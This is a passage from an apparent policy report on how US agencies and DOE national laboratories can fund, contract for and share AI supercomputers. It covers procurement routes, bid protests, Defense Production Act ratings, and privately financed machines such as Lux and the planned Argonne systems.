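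Advance appropriations would fit a staged cluster better. Congress would pass several years of funding in one law, and each instalment would become available in a later year. Vendors could plan for the whole order, lawmakers would see the full price, and a stopgap would not delay the later instalments. Congress used this method for the hydrogen projects in 2021. In 2026 the White House proposed moving $1.2 billion of that money to AI supercomputers, so a vendor could not count on a later instalment until the agency had committed it to a contract.

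## Contracts for buying AI hardware quickly

Once Congress has provided the money, a national laboratory's contractor could probably sign a $500 million contract for GPUs already on sale within 3 to 9 months. An agency buying for itself through a full competition would more likely need 6 to 15 months, and a losing bidder could then delay the work for up to 100 days.

$500 million would buy about 14,000 GPUs, with their servers and network, at the per-GPU cost of the first phase of Colossus 1. They would draw roughly 20 megawatts, half the power Oak Ridge prepared for Frontier, and equal about 1 percent of the largest private site. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume the buyer has the money and knows what it wants.

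| Route | Time to a signed order | Main legal limit | Exposure to a protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory subcontract | 3 to 9 months | DOE must consent | Normally none at GAO |
| Full competition under the FAR | 6 to 15 months | The agency must follow its published criteria | GAO or a federal court |
| Order under an existing contract | 2 to 6 months | The goods must fall within that contract's scope | GAO, for large orders |
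| Urgent-need exception | Weeks | Poor planning does not count as urgency | GAO or a federal court |
| Other transaction agreement | 2 to 6 months for a prototype, longer for the main order | The work must begin as research or a prototype | Limited at GAO |
| Cooperative research agreement | Cannot be used to buy | The laboratory may not pay its partner | None from a purchase |

### Buying through a laboratory

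A laboratory's M&O contractor runs the competition and sends its choice to DOE for consent. *970.4402-2 General requirements*, part of DOE's acquisition regulation, states that these purchases "are not Federal procurements". It directs contractors to use the best commercial practices and keep lead times short, though they must still hold a competition where practical. In 2018 Livermore's contractor needed consent for competitive subcontracts of $20 million or more, so a $500 million order would far exceed that threshold.

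Losing bidders have had little recourse outside the laboratory since GAO (1995) announced that it would no longer hear protests over M&O contractors' purchases unless DOE asked it to. GAO made the change because a court had held that such purchases were not made by a federal agency.

A construction firm tested this rule after losing a competition at Livermore. The firm argued that the government was in charge of the purchase because the laboratory's buyer had a ".gov" email address and had advertised the work on a federal website. GAO dismissed the protest in *Peter Vander Werff Construction, Inc* (2018) because the laboratory's contractor had evaluated the bids and chosen the winners itself. GAO does hear such cases when the agency has handled nearly all the substance of the purchase. If officials in Washington wrote the criteria for an AI cluster and picked the vendor, they could lose the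 protection from GAO protests that makes this route attractive.

Argonne bought hardware quickly in 2020, when it used pandemic relief money to add 24 Nvidia servers with 192 A100 GPUs to its Theta supercomputer. Congress passed the relief law on 27 March, and on 14 May, the day Nvidia launched the A100, Nvidia announced that the first order was going to Argonne. But the servers would have cost only about $5 million at list price, a hundredth of the cost of the order considered here, and they went into an existing computing centre.

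The joint purchase of Frontier and El Capitan took 13 to 15 months from the request for proposals to the main contracts, partly because the laboratories were negotiating over chips that did not yet exist. An order for finished GPUs should take less time, though DOE would probably examine a $500 million subcontract more closely than it did Argonne's small one.

### Full competition and the rewritten FAR

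An agency that buys directly must do more before inviting bids. At DOE, officials normally study the market, estimate the cost and, for many contracts, write an acquisition plan, according to GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2024).

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) already had a simpler procedure for buying commercial products, which include GPUs on general sale. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole regulation to make buying faster. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, first posted model text that nearly all agencies adopted as a temporary departure from the old rules. It began the formal rulemaking in June 2026. According to the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, the first proposals covered competition and emergency purchases, with comments due by 23 July.

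By late September the council had begun eight of the 12 rulemakings needed to replace the old FAR, the law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Wiley expects the most noticeable changes for contractors to be fewer requirements for commercial purchases and new rules on how officials may talk to bidders during a competition. In June, lawyers widely expected the final rules to take effect during 2026, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, but the proposals gave no date. The council would also have to review its rules at least every four years, according to the White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026).

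These changes could shorten an agency's GPU purchase by weeks. They would do less for the national laboratories, whose contractors do not buy directly under the FAR. The council also cannot abolish competition or protests, because Congress put both into law.

A losing bidder can protest to the agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. A timely protest to GAO normally suspends work on the contract, and GAO has 100 days to decide. GAO (2025) counted 1,688 new cases in fiscal 2025. It decided 380 protests on their merits and upheld 53, or 14 percent. Agencies often take corrective action before a decision, and SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* reports that 52 percent of protests led to a ruling against the agency or a voluntary correction. Losing vendors therefore have good reason to file, especially over $500 million.

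An agency can ask to keep working during a protest. At DOE, *933.104 Protests to GAO* requires a local lawyer and a senior programme official to agree, and the department's top procurement executive to approve. The protester can also go to the Court of Federal Claims, which has no 100-day limit and received more protests in 2025. A later section covers the Pentagon's cloud contracts, which show how long such a dispute can last.

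The council has proposed making complaints to the agency itself more attractive. In some of these reviews, a protester could see redacted copies of the final technical evaluation and the selection decision, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*. This might keep some disputes away from GAO, but the protester could also use the documents to add new complaints, which might strengthen a weak case.

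The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) made a purchase of about this size for its weather forecasts. In February 2020, it announced a contract worth up to $505 million over ten years for two supercomputers and their operation. They began producing forecasts in June 2022, 28 months later, not counting the time taken by the competition before the announcement. NOAA needed matching machines in different states, so that one could take over if the other failed, and had to move its forecasting software to them. A GPU order for research would not need the same precautions.

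### Existing contracts and urgent purchases

Agencies can buy hardware without holding a new open competition by ordering through an existing government contract. The General Services Administration, for example, negotiates terms and ceiling prices with many technology suppliers. An agency describes what it needs, collects quotes from suppliers on the contract, and places an order. Buying GPUs in standard servers this way could take a few months, if an existing contract covers the equipment and allows a large enough order.

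The agency still has to treat the suppliers fairly. Suppliers can generally protest to GAO if a civilian agency's order is worth more than $10 million. Protests over orders of this kind made up 359 of the 1,737 cases GAO closed in fiscal 2025.

GAO's annual report describes a dispute over an Air Force order for portable satellite terminals. The equipment is different, but the order was of a similar size and the dispute could easily arise over GPUs. The Air Force told bidders that their terminals had to be certified when they submitted their offers. It then chose iGov's $180 million offer, for a terminal that needed changes and a new certification, over ATP Gov's $300 million offer for a fully certified one. ATP protested that it would have offered a different, more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait.

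GAO upheld the protest in December 2024, finding that the government had broken its own rules. But ATP had missed the deadline for an automatic suspension, so iGov had kept working. The Air Force refused to reopen the competition, citing cost, delay and national security, and the purchase went ahead. A GPU buyer could make the same mistake by requiring a tested network design from every bidder and then letting the winner finish the tests later.

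The fastest route under the FAR is the exception for "unusual and compelling urgency". An agency may limit the number of bidders if waiting would cause the government serious harm, and it can write its formal justification after signing the contract. It must still request offers from as many suppliers as is practical, and the contract should normally last no more than a year. A supplier could deliver finished GPUs within that time.

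An agency would find it hard to show that an AI cluster qualified for the exception. By law, neither poor planning nor expiring funds can justify using it. Private companies have been building larger AI clusters for years, so a wish to catch up would not look like a sudden need. The case would be stronger after an attack on an existing government system or at the start of a war. No well-known GPU purchase of this size has relied on the exception, and Argonne did not need it for its pandemic order because its contractor was not subject to the FAR.

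### Other transactions and cooperative research

Other transaction agreements let an agency negotiate terms much as a company would, without following most procurement rules. They are meant for research and prototypes. DOE can use them for research, development and demonstration projects. After a successful prototype, the Defense Department can also give the same company a production order without another competition, if it awarded the prototype agreement competitively. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, aims to award prototype agreements in 60 to 90 days.

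The agency would have to explain what it was prototyping if it bought GPUs already on sale. It could reasonably test a new secure cluster with a few hundred GPUs, but it would have to finish the test before ordering the rest. This approach might suit a classified AI system with an unusual design, but a buyer who only wanted more standard servers would gain little from it.

In 2017 the Pentagon hired REAN Cloud under a prototype agreement to move some software to commercial cloud services, and in February 2018 it awarded the company a follow-on agreement worth up to $950 million. After criticism, the Pentagon cut the ceiling to $65 million. Oracle protested, and GAO upheld the protest in May 2018 because the prototype agreement had not provided for a follow-on and REAN had not finished the prototype. GAO does not normally review these agreements, but it will check whether an agency had the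 authority to use one.

A cooperative research and development agreement lets a laboratory and a company work on a project together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and computing time but may not pay the company, so it cannot use the agreement to buy GPUs. The company can contribute money or hardware. DOE, for example, uses these agreements to give manufacturers access to its supercomputers, and the companies pay part of the cost. The next section covers deals in which companies put their own machines at laboratories.

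### Priority ratings

After signing an order, the government may still have to wait behind larger customers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to give priority to contracts that promote national defence. The Commerce Department runs this priority system for most industrial goods. *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out some of the detailed rules.

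The buyer writes a rating and a required delivery date on the order. The supplier must normally accept the order and, if necessary, delay unrated orders to meet the date, even ones it accepted earlier. It passes the rating on to its own suppliers for the parts it needs. Orders rated DO go ahead of all unrated orders, and orders rated DX, a rating kept for programmes of the highest national priority, go ahead of those rated DO. The government still pays for the goods, and the law protects the supplier from damages if a rated order delays another customer's.

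A federal buyer needs formal approval to move to the front of Nvidia's queue, although ServeTheHome has described the process as checking a box. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an order approved in August, requires a finding that the programme is necessary or appropriate for national defence. The secretaries of defence, energy and homeland security can make such findings for programmes within their own fields. For most of the department, an office responsible for energy security then approves the priority rating, and the laboratory's contractor can use it only once authorised.

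NNSA issues ratings for its own programmes, while the Defense Department decides which of those programmes qualify for a DX rating. The new order tells NNSA to identify ratings early and include them in its instructions to contractors, which should help it buy a weapons supercomputer. A civilian AI programme is less certain to qualify for a rating, because DOE's own findings must concern energy or something directly related to it. Such a programme might need the Defense Department to declare that its cluster served a military programme.

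DOE used a rating for its three exascale machines, but there is no well-known case of an agency using one to get AI chips ahead of hyperscalers. In earlier work, GAO reported that agencies had trouble keeping track of their rated contracts during the pandemic, which is some reason for caution about using ratings widely.

A rating changes who gets the next chips but doesn't increase production. An order for 14,000 GPUs would have little effect on other customers. Matching the largest private site would take about a hundred times as many, and the companies that lost their place in line would have strong reasons to fight the decision. The act also has limited reach abroad, so the government can require Nvidia to reassign chips it controls but cannot order a factory in Taiwan to make more.

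Ratings can help with some building supplies, such as transformers, but cannot grant a permit or speed up power line construction. In March 2026 the president gave DOE direct authority to allocate contracts for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. Under DOE's August order, allocation, in which officials control how goods are distributed across a market, is an extraordinary step that must involve the department's senior leaders.

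To increase output, the government must use another part of the act, Title III, which offers loans, purchases and subsidies. Burr & Forman's *Unleashing the Defense Production Act to Boost Domestic Energy* explains that the White House opened this funding to five areas of the energy industry in April. Recent money has gone to oil and gas. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes support for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Even if the government put similar sums into chip factories or power equipment, new plants would take years to help a buyer.

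The powers are also temporary. Most of the act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and a law passed that November extended it to January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). DOE announced its refinery funding eight days after that date, which suggests that Congress had renewed at least some of the powers, though not necessarily the power to issue new ratings.

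According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, agencies cannot sign new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones during a lapse, but they can arguably place new orders under contracts that are already rated. A laboratory that expects to need GPUs over several years would therefore be safer with a rated contract in place before a lapse.

A House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but restrict priority ratings to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it 41–0 in April. Under the bill as written, an agency could not use a rating for an AI cluster merely because chips were scarce.

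### Is contract law the main cause of delay?

Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, complained in 2026 that federal purchasing was too slow for AI. "We can no longer have a five to seven year procurement cycle," Williams said at an Amazon Web Services event in Washington, according to GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*. Williams called all government spending on AI a rounding error next to industry's, and recommended cloud services because they keep pace with new technology. That recommendation suited the event's host, since Amazon sells cloud services and already works with NNSA, but Williams's account of the delay is consistent with NNSA's own record.

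El Capitan took about seven years to go from the request for proposals to classified use, but choosing the vendor and agreeing on terms took less than a fifth of that time. For Frontier, those steps took 23 percent of the time to acceptance. Both laboratories bought their machines outside the FAR and without GAO protests, so neither the FAR nor protests can explain the long wait.

GAO's 2024 audit identified 18 DOE purchases from fiscal 2017 through 2022 in which officials cancelled the request for bids, ended the contract soon after award, or both. Changed or poorly defined requirements were a factor in 14 of them, which made up 99.8 percent of the 18 purchases' combined value of $41.1 billion. DOE officials told GAO that they had not studied the problem.

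The finding is less favourable to contract law than it first appears. Three cases account for almost all the money: a contract to run two nuclear weapons plants and two contracts for cleaning up nuclear waste. In each, DOE chose a winner, a losing bidder protested, and DOE then decided that its needs had changed. For the weapons plants, DOE requested bids in November 2020, made an award a year later and abandoned it in May 2022. Officials may have had good reasons to change the work, but the protests gave them time and an occasion to do so. The cases are also weak evidence about buying GPUs, which are much easier to specify than a decade of nuclear clean-up.

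In 2017 the Department of Energy's headquarters cancelled a competition for information technology support after its requirements changed significantly. In 2022 a company successfully protested the department's award of a cybersecurity contract because the winner had not met a condition the department had set. Requirements and contract law are hard to separate in practice, because an agency must describe what it wants before it can compare bids fairly, and a vague or unnecessary condition gives a losing bidder something to contest.

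DOE cannot easily measure how much time it loses to these problems. GAO recommended in 2006 that the department track delays in awarding contracts, and DOE reported that it had acted on the advice. The new audit found that DOE still had no such data.

The work before a request for proposals can take as long as the competition itself. NNSA took about eight months to get from a confirmed need for its next weapons supercomputer to a procurement plan. A shared specification for standard GPU servers could save much of this time, but a laboratory would still have to decide what the cluster was for and who would use it.

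Funding can take even longer, because an appropriation comes 18 months or more after a laboratory requests it. A faster contract would not help an agency that was still waiting for permission to spend. The current stopgap law also bars the Pentagon from starting new production programmes, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026).

Preparing the site could take longer than any other step if the laboratory had no hall ready. The first phases at Abilene and New Carlisle each took about 16 months, even though their builders did not have to follow federal procurement rules. A government buyer could prepare the building while it chose a vendor, but only if it already had money for construction.

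Contract law matters most when those other problems have been solved. If an agency already has an appropriation, a clear specification and an empty hall with 20 megawatts of power, a full FAR competition could be the longest part of a $500 million GPU purchase, and a laboratory subcontract might save half a year. Without the hall, GPUs bought through the faster route could sit in a warehouse for those six months.

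## Privately financed AI machines at national laboratories

A national laboratory with room for a cluster but no appropriation to buy one could let a company pay for the GPUs. In October 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) announced three AI machines to be financed in roughly this way. Companies would pay for part of each machine, install it at a laboratory and keep part of its computing time. By December 2026 only the smallest of the three, Lux at Oak Ridge, was running, and it had opened about six months late. Argonne had not announced delivery of the other two, Equinox and Solstice, and was seeking at least $6 billion of private money for a centre of Solstice's size.

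### The terms of the deals

DOE announced nine supercomputers that week: two for Oak Ridge, five for Argonne and two for Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico (Zhang, 2025, *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*). Three of the Argonne machines are for running finished models and for training staff. The Los Alamos machines, Mission and Vision, are due in 2027, and the laboratory said their funding depended on future appropriations.

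In an ordinary purchase, the Department of Energy (DOE) pays the whole price of a supercomputer with money from Congress. Under its new public-private partnership model, a company covers part of the cost with money or equipment, and the two share the computing power. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) predicted that the model would cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer from years to months.

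The model can also avoid the lease-scoring rules, since a company can spend its own money without budget authority. But this works only if the company runs a real risk of not finding enough paying users. If DOE promised to rent enough computing time to repay the company, the White House budget office would have good reason to treat the promise like a capital lease and require most of the money at signing.

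The companies and DOE have published few of the terms.

| Term | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Lux and Discovery, a second Oak Ridge machine, cost over $1 billion together | How much DOE and each company pay |
| Ownership | Oak Ridge operates Lux on DOE's behalf | Who owns the hardware |
| Computing time | Half of Lux is for DOE's AI programme and half for paid use | AMD's share of the paid half, and any split for Equinox or Solstice |
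| Competition | DOE held one for Discovery | How DOE chose the partners for Lux, Equinox and Solstice |
| Liability | Nothing | Who pays if a machine fails, data leaks or a partner withdraws |

When Zhang asked how much each side was paying, spokespeople for the laboratories gave no further details. DOE has not said what type of contract it used. If it used a cooperative research agreement, DOE's own share would need a separate contract. Without knowing the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether DOE got a good price or whether another chip maker would have offered more.

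### Lux's first year

DOE planned to have Lux working in early 2026. Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, told Reuters that it would come online within six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD, HPE to build two new supercomputers for the Energy Department* (2025). His estimate implied a start by late April.

In June 2026 OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing centre that runs Lux, still described the machine in the future tense. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* reported that Lux was under construction in July and that the first funded projects were due to start in October. An AMD press release in StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026) also gave October. Lux entered the TOP500 in 14th place on 16 November, with a score of 220.79 petaflops. Four days later, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live.

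Lux therefore first ran as a complete system between July and mid-November, and users probably got access in October or November. That is 12 to 13 months after the announcement, about twice as long as Streiffer had predicted. It is still much faster than Frontier, which took 47 months from the contract announcement to general use. The comparison somewhat favors Lux because it leaves out DOE and AMD's negotiations before October 2025, whose length nobody has disclosed.

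Private money may have had little to do with how quickly Lux was deployed. AMD had launched Lux's GPU, the MI355X, in June 2025, so Oak Ridge did not have to wait for AMD to finish designing it. Lux also has only 504 nodes, fewer than Polaris, which Argonne bought under the ordinary rules, and it went into an existing computing centre. Its GPU had been on the market for about 16 months when researchers could first use the machine, compared with 17 months for Frontier's.

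Lux's TOP500 rank understates its value for AI. Its score is less than a sixth of Frontier's, but AMD designed Lux's MI355X GPUs mainly for low-precision arithmetic. OLCF lists a peak of 5 petaflops per GPU for training with 8-bit numbers. The chip runs about half as fast at 16 bits, so the 4,032 GPUs have a combined peak of about 10 exaflops, or 70 percent of Frontier's. A team using the whole machine for 90 days at 30 percent efficiency could do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the estimate for training GPT-4. Lux is still tiny by the standards of private clusters, with less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

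DOE may once have planned a larger version of Lux. Streiffer told Reuters that Lux would have three times El Capitan's AI performance, but Lux's 8-bit peak of 20 exaflops is only about 1.2 times El Capitan's benchmark score of 16.7. Lockwood lists Lux at 10,000 GPUs, which would give it an 8-bit peak of 50 exaflops, almost exactly three times El Capitan's score. The match could be a coincidence, and neither AMD nor Oak Ridge has announced a reduction in Lux's size.

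Oracle's role in Lux has also become unclear. In October 2025, AMD named Oracle's cloud business as one of the machine's four developers, and OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) said Lux would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure. But when Lux joined the TOP500, Oak Ridge's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, credited only the laboratory, AMD and HPE with deploying it.

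### Sharing Lux with paying users

OLCF expects Lux to supply 3.5 million node-hours a year, about 79 percent of what its 504 nodes could provide running continuously. Half goes to the Genesis Mission, DOE's AI-for-science programme. That half equals about 1,600 GPUs running all year, so the government's share of Lux has fewer GPUs than Polaris, though Lux's chips are much faster.

The other half is for companies and public bodies that pay to use it and can keep their results private. AMD uses some of this time to develop and test its products and offers some to new partners. Since OLCF describes all of this half as paid access, AMD may be buying its time instead of receiving it in return for its investment. If so, DOE could use the fees to help pay for running the machine.

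Each outside partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours every six months, enough to run about 40 nodes continuously. Five buyers at that minimum would fill the paid half. Partners can start in any month, sign up for six months to five years, and use their hours for jobs of any size up to almost the full machine. This suits a company that needs thousands of GPUs for a couple of weeks but cannot keep them busy for a year.

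Arena Physica, a company that builds AI models for designing antennas and chip packages, said on 12 November that it would train its next model on Lux with AMD. It has not disclosed how much time it will get or whether it will pay, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026). The current version has 350 million parameters, so the next one probably won't need much of the machine.

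### Discovery, bought the ordinary way

DOE announced Lux and Discovery on the same day, for the same laboratory and with the same two main suppliers, AMD and HPE. It bought Discovery through what it called the "traditional procurement model".

| | Lux | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier chosen through | Process not public | Competition |
| First public sign | Announcement in October 2025 | Planned purchase became public in 2023 |
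| GPU | AMD MI355X, already on sale | AMD MI430X, still in development when announced |
| Promised date | Early 2026 | 2028 |
| Status in December 2026 | Running | Delivery phase due to start by September 2027 |
| Main purpose | AI, shared with paying users | Successor to Frontier |

Discovery will have taken about five years from its first public sign to its arrival, compared with about one for Lux, but the two approaches produce different machines. DOE wants Discovery to far exceed Frontier's performance, and just matching Frontier's 64-bit score would take six machines like Lux, or about 25,000 GPUs. According to SiliconANGLE, Oak Ridge also wanted a design with a new processor and GPU that would let researchers move their programs from Frontier easily.

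SiliconANGLE also cites a Reuters report that the government will share both machines' capacity with the companies, but DOE's announcement links sharing only to the new model. If DOE keeps all of Discovery, it can assign the machine to a single project without displacing paying customers, though it would still have to displace researchers.

Lux is small enough that DOE could also have ordered it in the ordinary way, without private finance. At the previous section's rough hardware price of about $36,000 per GPU, it would cost around $145 million. That is a little over half of Oak Ridge's yearly computing budget, and the laboratory has spread larger sums over several years through leases. If AMD paid half, DOE saved perhaps $70 million.

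### Equinox and Solstice

The Argonne machines are much more ambitious. In October 2025, ALCF's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* announced two machines in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle: Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice, with 100,000. Argonne said construction for Equinox would begin immediately, with delivery expected in 2026, but gave no date for Solstice. In the meantime, Oracle would let DOE's researchers use GPUs in its cloud.

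Around June 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as in the planning stages. The laboratory intended to put Equinox in its existing computing building. The following month, ALCF described the two systems as "still in early stages of development". Argonne had announced no delivery by early December, so Equinox will almost certainly miss its 2026 date.

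Equinox was delayed even though, like Lux, it was to have private partners, finished chips, and a place in an existing building. It needed about two and a half times as many GPUs as Lux. At the power per GPU of Colossus 2's first cluster, they would draw about 22 megawatts, in a building that already houses Aurora, which draws up to 39 megawatts. The laboratory has not explained the delay. Argonne may have needed more power and cooling than Oak Ridge did, or the partners may not have agreed on who would pay.

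Solstice is the only announced machine at a DOE laboratory that would approach the size of recent private training clusters. With chips like those at Colossus 2, it would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. Over 90 days at 30 percent efficiency, it could do about 5.8 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than the estimated total for training Grok 4. If the partners kept half of Solstice, as on Lux, a training run of Grok 4's size would take about five months on the government's half.

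### Argonne's search for $6 billion

On 21 July 2026 Argonne asked companies, universities and other organisations how they might build, pay for and use a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money in its first 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center*. The laboratory wanted to use little taxpayer money. Replies were due on 21 August.

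The centre is probably Solstice under a new name, or a larger project that includes it. The centre and Solstice would each have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs on Argonne's campus. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reported that Argonne still needed one or more long-term partners to integrate the system or provide its infrastructure. Oracle would have been the obvious choice under the 2025 plan. The published accounts of the request name Nvidia as the anchor partner but do not mention Oracle, although ALCF still listed Oracle as a partner in Solstice and Equinox that month. Oracle may have stepped back, or may be one of several candidates for a role Argonne decided to open up.

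Six billion dollars, or $60,000 per GPU, is a plausible price for a first phase. Including buildings, the first phase of Colossus 1 cost about $53,000 per GPU and the first cluster of Colossus 2 about $83,000. Argonne could not pay $6 billion from DOE's science computing budget.

An investor would have to get that money back from users. If $6 billion covered the whole machine, the chips lasted five years and the owner wanted an 8 percent return, the owner would need about $1.5 billion a year. If the GPUs were busy 90 percent of the time and the owner could charge for all of those hours, that would be about $1.90 per GPU-hour, before electricity and staff. If the government took half of those hours for free, the other customers would have to pay about $3.80 per GPU-hour.

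Those customers could rent GPUs from ordinary cloud companies, so they would need a reason to pay extra at Argonne. Access to DOE's data and scientists might be worth the extra price to a drug company, but probably not to most AI developers. Nvidia could lower the cost by supplying GPUs at a discount, or DOE could contribute land, power lines and staff. DOE could also pay for its half, but that would cost around $750 million a year, two-thirds of the science computing programme's budget. A long-term promise to pay it would also bring back the scoring problem.

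Argonne also asked how a consortium of universities and medical centres might share the centre. CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 academic computing organisations, replied on 20 August. It asked for an affordable tier for researchers and students, including those at less wealthy universities, and a way for smaller institutions to reserve capacity together. It worried that private finance would otherwise give more computing to the largest users without widening access. These are sensible requests for a public laboratory, but discounts would make the investment harder to repay.

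The July document was a request for information, which helps a buyer plan but commits nobody to anything. Argonne National Laboratory has since pointed readers to a page of questions and answers about it. By early December, Argonne had not named an investor or opened a competition for one. Even if it signed a partner that month and finished the first phase in 18 months, the centre would open in mid-2028. If the largest private site kept doubling every seven months, it would by then be about six times as large as Colossus 2 is now. Argonne's centre would have about 3 percent of that site's computing power.

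### How the Genesis Mission pays for computing

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The DOE-led programme aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. For the machines in this section, it mostly determines who uses the computing. It has half of Lux's time and is supposed to be the main user of the Argonne machines.

It has much less power to buy anything. The order told the energy secretary to identify computers that the government and its partners already had, and Lockwood notes that the programme started without additional funding. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 federal agencies have since committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help. The agencies'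 money supports a wide range of research, and the companies' contributions are partly services, which DOE cannot spend on a cluster.

Both chambers of Congress have rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's new AI office. A Senate committee instead recommended about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Congress has not yet agreed on a final budget, and until it passes one, the stopgap measure funds the programme at last year's rate.

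Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and the head of the programme, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding". Gil has been lobbying Congress for months and called it an indispensable partner. Even if companies pay for the GPUs, DOE still needs money from Congress to staff the centres, prepare its data and pay the researchers who use the machines.

Critics say the programme takes money from other science. DOE announced $320 million of Genesis funding in December 2025 and another $293 million in March 2026. According to Lockwood, the first package included programmes older than Genesis, such as $79 million for SciDAC, which pairs scientists with computing experts, and $16 million for a fusion experiment. Lockwood understands that DOE took the $293 million from other offices' research budgets, relabelled it and made researchers compete to get it back.

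In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that the office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The older items in the $320 million package are weak evidence of diversion, because relabelling an existing programme takes nothing from its researchers. The $293 million package is better evidence if Lockwood is right about where the money came from, because applicants practically had to include a company willing to make a binding commitment. A physicist with no use for AI and no industrial partner could then lose funding even if DOE's total science budget stayed the same.

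Neither package paid for Lux, Equinox or Solstice, as far as DOE's published breakdowns show. But the same dispute would probably return if DOE had to find several hundred million dollars a year for computing time at Argonne. The 2027 budget request already proposed more money for supercomputers and less for research.

### Federal land for private data centres

DOE can also lease land to a company that wants to build a data centre for its own use. In April 2025 DOE asked developers how they might use its land for AI infrastructure. It listed 16 possible sites and hoped to have the first data centres running by the end of 2027. In July it chose four for the first round: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina and a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky. Zhang reported that by the end of October DOE was soliciting proposals for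 data centres at its laboratories.

These sites can save a developer time because DOE owns large areas with security fences, some of which already have strong grid connections. The former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio, where OpenAI is to use a data centre, once needed about 2 gigawatts, more than the capacity of any AI site operating in November 2026. A developer would still need to find generators, since the power plants that once served the site now have other customers.

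A July 2025 executive order told agencies to offer federal land for large data centres and to speed up their environmental reviews. Argonne cited the order when it announced Equinox and Solstice. However, leasing federal land is a government decision that can require an environmental review, so a developer might move faster on private land that already has permits.

A land lease gives the government rent and perhaps some jobs and local tax revenue, but it does not automatically provide any computing. At Lux, laboratory staff run the machine and a federal programme gets half the computing time, whereas an ordinary tenant runs its own data centre and chooses its own customers. If DOE wants a share of the GPUs in return for land, it has to negotiate that before signing the lease. Its bargaining position is strongest at sites with spare power, which developers find hardest to get elsewhere.

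### Could the government take the whole machine?

A government that needed to train a frontier model quickly would want a whole machine for months. DOE could arrange this on Frontier by changing its own allocation policies, though that would anger many researchers. On Lux, DOE would also have to interrupt users who had paid for time, some of whom may have agreements lasting up to five years.

Oak Ridge staff manage the machine's queue and accounts, so they could give every node to one project within hours. Whether they may legally do so depends on the agreements with AMD and the other users. The published terms don't give DOE the right to take over the paid half in an emergency. If the agreements don't either, DOE would probably have to negotiate with each user or pay for breaking its agreements.

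The Defense Production Act might offer another route, because its priority powers can cover services as well as goods. If those powers were in force, the government could try to place a rated order for computing time that would take priority over commercial customers' orders. The government can also take private property for public use if a law authorises the taking and the government pays fair compensation, but a dispute over the price of a few months on a GPU cluster could easily last longer than the training run.

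A government would need more than legal access to Lux to do secret work on it. Lux has the same "moderate" security controls as Frontier, which allow export-controlled data but not classified information. To protect a model's weights from foreign intelligence services, the government would have to remove the other users, isolate the network and check equipment that private partners had been using. Building a separate cluster might be quicker than converting one that Oak Ridge had designed for sharing.

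DOE could solve part of the problem by negotiating in advance the right to take over private capacity in an emergency. In the Argonne example, the private half of the machine has to earn about $750 million a year, so taking it for 90 days would cost at least $185 million in compensation. That is far less than the $6 billion needed to own the whole centre, and the government would pay it only if it used the right.

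The harder part would be finding customers who accepted the risk. A company running thousands of short jobs could move some of them elsewhere, but an AI developer might lose its market position if the government stopped its training run halfway. It would want a lower price, long notice or a guarantee of replacement GPUs. The investor would then earn less and might ask DOE for a fixed yearly payment to make up the difference. If DOE wants to be more certain of getting the whole machine, it will have to cover more of the machine's cost with appropriations.

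## Renting cloud capacity or owning the machines

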